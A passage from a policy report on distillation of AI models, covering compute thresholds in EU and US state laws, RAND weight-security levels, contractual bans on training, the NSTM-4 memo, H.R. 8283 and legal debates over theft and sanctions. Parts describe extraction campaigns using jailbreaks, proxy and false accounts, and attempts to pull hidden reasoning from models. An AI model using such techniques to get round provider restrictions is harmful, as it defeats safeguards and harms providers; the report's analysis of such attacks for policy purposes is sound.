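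The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power suits distillation better than a computation threshold does, because it depends on what the student model can do. But the standard rises as the leading models improve, so a student that trails them by six months might escape designation even if it is as capable as a model that qualified six months earlier.

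### One student under three laws

Suppose a company trains a student model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The training includes 400 billion tokens of private answers from a closed teacher model with 100 billion active parameters, whose developer used just over 10²⁶ operations. The company then offers the student in New York, California and the EU.

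Generating the answers took 8 × 10²² operations, which brings the EU total to 5.08 × 10²⁴, about half the systemic-risk threshold. To reach the threshold, the company would need about 25 trillion tokens of answers, over 60 times as many as it used. The table also shows New York's original text, which set a $5 million minimum. Training the student would cost about $7 million, enough to meet that minimum, assuming a price of $2 per hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

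| Law | Does it cover the student? | Duties of the student's developer | What the regulator would need to know about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, original text | Yes, if the student is smaller than the teacher and similarly capable | None, unless it had spent over $100 million on frontier models | Whose answers it used, the size and abilities of both models, and the computing cost |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | None for this model | Total training computation |
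| California | No | None for this model | Total training computation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, as a general-purpose model without presumed systemic risk | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Training computation, the number of private answers generated, and the teacher's approximate size |

The EU duties apply wherever the company is based. If the company released the student model under a suitable open-source licence, it could avoid the documentation duties but would still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The teacher model's developer has frontier or systemic-risk duties under all three current laws, but none of those duties pass to the student model's developer.

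Outsiders usually don't know a closed teacher's size, but that makes little difference here. If generating the answers had taken ten times the estimated computation, the student's total would rise by 14%, well within the 30% error that the guidelines allow. A dishonest developer might not report the answers, since doing so could reveal that it had broken the teacher's terms of service. But even with the answers counted, this student is far below the threshold. To decide whether it belonged in the stricter category, the Commission would need tests of its capabilities more than records of its training data.

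### What developers' safety frameworks must include

California and New York require large developers to produce frameworks covering ten topics. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. None of the topics concerns copying a model from its outputs, and neither law makes resistance to extraction a condition of deployment. New York's original text would have banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that ban.

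A developer could still include such a condition in its framework, and both states would then require a large developer to comply with it. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the developer could drop the condition if it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

To make the condition meaningful, the developer would have to train a student model on its own model's answers before release and measure how much those answers helped.

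Companies wrote safety frameworks before these laws existed. RAND cites the first versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, as documents that match safety requirements, including security, to a model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI has also presented API access as a way to protect its models, though this protection doesn't extend to their answers. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company said it offered its most capable models through an API so that their weights, source code and other sensitive information "remain controlled".

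### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights defines five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: cybercrime groups and insiders
- SL4: standard operations by leading state hacking organisations
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states

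To develop the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and collected estimates of how feasible each of its 38 attack routes would be for each type of attacker. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, RAND put extraction and distillation in a category of attacks specific to AI, along with flaws in machine-learning software and prompts that make a system run hostile code. RAND generally required evidence that an attack had worked in the real world. It made an exception for routes that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely to work, including several in the AI-specific category.

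RAND's study covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights but excludes protection against the misuse of legitimate APIs. A high security level therefore shows that a developer can protect its weight files from strong attackers, but it doesn't measure how well the model resists distillation.

RAND's practical reasons for focusing on weights also don't apply to a model's answers. RAND cites the size of the weight file, and also notes that few tasks require reading all of it, so a developer can put it behind an interface that prevents copying.

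The 400 billion tokens in the example would take up about 1.6 terabytes at four bytes each, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes. Although the amounts are similar, a developer can block almost every large transfer of weights without affecting customers, but it would have to shut down its service to block the answers.

A later RAND report extends the approach to algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build and train better models. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and concludes that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread throughout an organisation. Stolen insights could also make a copy cheaper by reducing the cost of the training that a teacher model's answers don't replace.

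RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has released it publicly. But if someone publishes a capable student of a closed teacher model, guarding the teacher's weights still protects the developer's property and any abilities the student lacks.

### Contracts that forbid training on outputs

Contracts can restrict distillation directly, whatever the size of the student model. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they receive. A licence for open weights can ban or allow such training. To enforce a ban, the provider has to show that the other side agreed to the terms and broke them, but not that the student is dangerous or that its training used a particular amount of computation.

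A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. Suppose a customer collects a million answers from a closed model and posts them online, and a laboratory that has never had an account downloads them to train a student model. The customer may have broken the provider's terms, but the laboratory never accepted those terms, so the provider would need another legal basis for a claim against it. This case is realistic, because researchers built copies of ChatGPT in 2023 using conversations that other people had posted on a sharing site.

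A laboratory that buys access through a reseller may have agreed only to the reseller's terms, not the provider's. The provider can require resellers to impose the same ban on their customers, but an unauthorised reseller has little reason to do so. If a laboratory opens an account under a false name, the provider may have a valid claim, but it must first identify the customer and may then have to enforce a judgment abroad.

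The ban also doesn't bind someone who downloads an open-weight student, because they have made no agreement with the teacher's provider. They accept the licence of the company that released the student, and they may not know whose answers it was trained on.

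## Measures aimed at extraction itself and the dispute over them

Contracts bind only those who accept them, and the export and safety laws described so far apply to weights, chips or models above a certain size. In 2026, the White House and Congress began to consider penalties for extraction itself, whatever the size of the student model. By late November, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation but had apparently not penalised any of them for it.

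### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios sent NSTM-4, the White House memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy models, to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he accused those responsible of using jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its provider's restrictions) and tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

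Kratsios committed the administration to four steps, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes from the memo:

- tell US AI companies who is attempting large-scale distillation and how
- help the companies coordinate their defences
- develop best practices with industry for detecting and stopping extraction
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

The first three steps would help providers, while the fourth only commits the administration to considering penalties. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a US think tank, called for specific accountability mechanisms and for policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. According to Government Executive (2026), a presidential memorandum in June directed the defense secretary, the NSA director and others to work with companies to prevent the theft or copying of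 advanced models.

The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios also conceded that the copyists can't reproduce the full capabilities of US models, which agrees with the training experiments described earlier. Sokhansanj points out that Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. He therefore objects to the scale of the campaigns and how the companies got the answers, not to the technique.

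### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill with penalties on 15 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, protects closed models with US owners. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

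- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it relies on false or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms of use that specifically ban training other models on the outputs

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, their concentration on particular skills, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. They wouldn't have to find the model's answers in a laboratory's training data, which they could rarely examine. They could use evidence such as MiniMax's reported switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

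The bill's opening statement describes extraction as a way to acquire a model's weights and architecture. Published attacks on commercial language models have recovered only a final layer. However, the bill's definition doesn't depend on the opening statement being accurate, because it covers any training on a model's answers.

If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign extractors and the resellers that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The President could block the property of the identified entities under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on economic sanctions.

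A committee of officials would also have to vote, within 210 days of enactment, on adding extractors to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. Read literally, this requirement covers only attacks made after the State Department finishes its first assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover only attacks in the following 30 days and would exclude a laboratory that had stopped its attacks before then. Officials could still list that laboratory under their existing powers.

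Press accounts differ on whether the House has passed the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's May cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), records only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) shows that Huizenga offered the text again in June as an amendment to a larger bill, with the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the federal government to pass the Act in mid-November, so it had evidently not become law by then. There is no good evidence that the full House had approved it.

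### How broad the definition is

The bill covers extractors from any foreign country, although its supporters talk mainly about China. Its "entities of concern" include companies based in China or Russia and any other foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. It sets no minimum number of queries. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation is narrower, requiring both large scale and a link to a foreign adversary.

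Suppose a Canadian university fine-tunes a spelling corrector on 2,000 answers from a closed US model. If the provider's terms ban training any model on its outputs, the university has carried out a model extraction attack. If the terms ban only competing products, it probably hasn't. The provider could change the result by rewriting its terms, without approval from Congress.

何 (2026) reports this as one of the main objections from critics of the bill in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Chinese-language news report. The critics would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also object that the government could put a company on the public list largely on the word of the AI company accusing it, and they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Their other proposals include explicit protection for open-source development and safety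 research.

Supporters can reply that the bill exempts training that complies with a provider's terms and doesn't require sanctions against universities. Just Security argues that this discretion is useful because the President can offer to hold back sanctions if a laboratory stops. But the State Department would have no such discretion over the public list, which would have to include every extractor that its assessments identified as active in the past year. A minimum scale would solve much of this problem while still covering every campaign that Anthropic reported.

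Rules against distillation also concern open-model developers, who use it in their ordinary work. Sokhansanj cites Lambert's view that distillation helps train smaller models, many of them open, and warns that badly targeted rules could keep legitimate open models out of the market. H.R. 8283 applies only to foreign persons, so it wouldn't punish American developers for distillation, but it could affect them indirectly if they build on a sanctioned company's models.

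### Whether distillation is theft

The bill's title refers to extraction as theft, and the House committee on competition with China wants the Commerce Department to treat it as industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sokhansanj argues that existing law gives this label little support.

Copyright protects a model's software code, but a distiller never copies the code. A model's answers are a poor basis for a copyright claim because US copyright law requires a human author. Patent law is also a weak basis for a claim, since a distiller can train on the answers without using a patented method. Sokhansanj adds that the leading AI companies haven't claimed patent infringement.

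Trade secret law is a closer fit. It protects valuable information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Weights clearly qualify, but ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account. The providers' best argument is that someone with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn far more about a model than any normal customer can.

The federal appeals court case *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* offers some support for that argument. Compulife kept a database of life insurance prices and let the public request individual quotes online. The court let it pursue a trade secret claim over the mass collection of those quotes, which allegedly gave a competitor enough of the database to threaten Compulife's business. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't extend to distillation, because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

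The distinction is sound for ordinary distillation. In the Compulife case, each insurance quote came directly from the database, so enough quotes would reproduce it, whereas millions of a chatbot's answers don't reproduce any of its weights. Weight recovery is much more like Compulife. The researchers who found the secret widths of OpenAI's models might have faced a serious trade secret claim if they hadn't had the company's permission.

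Hidden reasoning could also strengthen a claim. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers had obtained full private chains of thought, but sees no evidence that they have. Google and Anthropic reported attempts to extract the hidden text, but those reports don't establish that copyists got it. A model asked to reconstruct its reasoning may write a new explanation that differs from the original.

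### Computer fraud and false accounts

Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter a part of the system that is closed to them, whatever their purpose. A paying customer who breaks a ban on training therefore generally doesn't exceed their access under the Act.

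False credentials can change this. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of defendants who had entered other people's details to get past a check on a public state website. An account under an invented name falls between the two cases, because the copyist lies to get in but then uses the same service as any other customer. The argument for an offence is stronger if the provider has already banned the copyist.

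CNAS takes a firmer view of the criminal law, calling some of the activity around extraction "likely criminal". It argues that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud as well as a breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Wire fraud is a useful alternative for prosecutors because it depends on deception rather than the limits of the user's access. But both charges would rest on the false account, so CNAS's argument doesn't show that distillation itself is theft.

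The table applies these rules to a foreign laboratory that wants answers from a closed, US-owned model whose terms ban training. The entries are readings of the law, not court rulings.

| What the laboratory does | Breach of the provider's terms | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | H.R. 8283, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on answers that others posted online | No, because it never accepted them | No | Probably not, because it sent no queries |
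| Opens an account in its own name and ignores the ban | Yes | Probably not | Attack |
| Returns under a false name after the provider bans it | Yes | Possibly an offence | Attack |
| Uses another customer's stolen account key | Unclear | Probably an offence | Attack |
| Trains on an open-weight model's outputs instead | No | No | Not an attack |

The bill would make the largest difference in the second case, where the laboratory deceives nobody. Sokhansanj wants the law to focus on the third and fourth cases. He also fears that if Congress defined distillation as trade secret theft to punish Chinese companies, US companies would use that definition against domestic competitors.

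That would be a large change for an industry that has itself trained on other people's work. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing US AI companies for using their work without permission or payment.

### No sanctions over distillation so far

By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

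On 23 November, the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which is one of the six accused firms. The department cited a risk that Apex would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever done so, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. The department gave the same reason for six other companies it listed that day. That day's listings were its first since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, so it can't have listed anyone over distillation in between.

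The Treasury Department announced an investigation in July, but no findings or sanctions appear to have followed.

An Entity List entry would in any case be a weak way to stop extraction. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules, and the Commerce Department normally refuses. But CNAS points out that the department doesn't currently treat API answers as exports, so a US provider could lawfully keep answering the company's queries. The department listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 over military uses of AI, yet US agencies allege that the company had collected billions of tokens from US models by mid-2026.

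CNAS therefore wants the President to declare a national emergency and use IEEPA. Under its proposal, the government would first ban US companies from providing AI services to the accused developers and block the property of the resellers that help them. If the developers didn't stop, the government would block their property too.

CNAS is inconsistent about what the order would achieve. It says the order would give the government independent authority to ban AI services, but later says that without the Remote Access Security Act, designations under IEEPA couldn't fully prevent US providers from answering queries. The first claim is more convincing because a ban on services doesn't depend on whether an answer counts as an export.

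Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would stop distillation, and thinks they may work better as punishment or a foreign policy tool. Resellers' prices support his doubt, since CNAS found that one large reseller lists the cost of banned accounts alongside its ordinary operating expenses. Sanctions would hurt more than a closed account, but only for a business that needs US banks, suppliers or customers.

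The two sides disagree most about how much proof the government needs before it acts. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports H.R. 8283 partly because it believes distillation lets China get around chip controls. Sokhansanj wants the government to measure the effect first. Just Security expects the bill's assessment to show what part distillation plays in each laboratory's work. The bill requires officials to assess the consequences of successful attacks, but doesn't require them to measure how much the answers improved a model trained on them. Requiring that measurement would give both sides something they want.

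### Sharing information between competitors

Both sides support helping US companies compare evidence so that they can detect campaigns spread across several providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information by April 2026, and the September advisory asked companies to do more.

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, which makes AI companies' lawyers cautious about sharing information. If three leading companies agreed on which customers to refuse, or exchanged details of what customers buy, a court might treat this as collusion. According to Just Security, narrow sharing about fraudulent accounts would probably be lawful, since courts weigh the benefits of such sharing against its harm to competition. But companies would have to assess each arrangement separately, and Bloomberg reported in April that this legal uncertainty was limiting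 what they shared.

Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns. Congress then wrote an antitrust exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It later extended the act only until 30 September 2026 while it considered a longer renewal.

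Even a renewed exemption wouldn't fully settle the question. CNAS notes that the exemption covers threat indicators and defensive measures, while distillation misuses a commercial service without malware or a break-in. CNAS and Just Security both want the two agencies to issue guidance on distillation. Just Security also proposes a permanent exemption in law.

Privacy law creates a separate difficulty, because the Stored Communications Act restricts providers from disclosing customers' messages and records except to protect the provider's own rights or property. CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical texts give the same code, so two companies could discover that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But with an ordinary hash, changing one word gives an unrelated code, so copyists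 who reword their prompts would avoid a match. Account and network details are therefore probably more useful to exchange.

Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. According to Johnson, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers rely on. H.R. 8283 leaves the same problem to companies' terms of service, but an overly broad definition would do less damage in voluntary guidance.

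Harrigan told Johnson that foreign companies can stay 6 to 12 months behind the United States while spending 5 to 10% as much. That would be a 10- to 20-fold saving, much larger than the several-fold reduction in computation that Epoch AI tentatively estimates.

### What would change for a laboratory abroad

For a laboratory in China that already uses false accounts, the measures differ mainly in whether they make querying harder or punish the laboratory in some other way.

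| Measure | Stage in November 2026 | Effect on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing under NSTM-4 | Begun, with legal limits | Providers may find and close its accounts sooner |
| NIST standards | Bill proposed | The same, at providers that adopt them |
| Public list of attackers | In H.R. 8283, not law | Damages its reputation but doesn't ban any transaction |
| Entity List | Available, unused for distillation | Makes US chips and other goods harder to buy, but doesn't ban queries |
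| Ban on AI services under IEEPA | Proposed by CNAS | Makes it illegal for US providers to serve it, so it must keep hiding its identity |
| Blocking its property under IEEPA | Proposed by CNAS and in H.R. 8283 | Cuts it off from US payments, hosting and customers |
| Prosecution for fraud | Available | Puts staff at risk if they travel, but has little direct effect in China |

Like the access rules discussed earlier, a ban on services would mainly give US providers and resellers a stronger reason to check their customers. Blocking a laboratory's property would be the harshest penalty, but Just Security warns that it would raise difficult questions for US companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

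Just Security also cites research suggesting that abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories reach other laboratories through published techniques and open-weight models. A penalty aimed at one company can't easily stop that spread, because the other laboratories don't need to query the US model.
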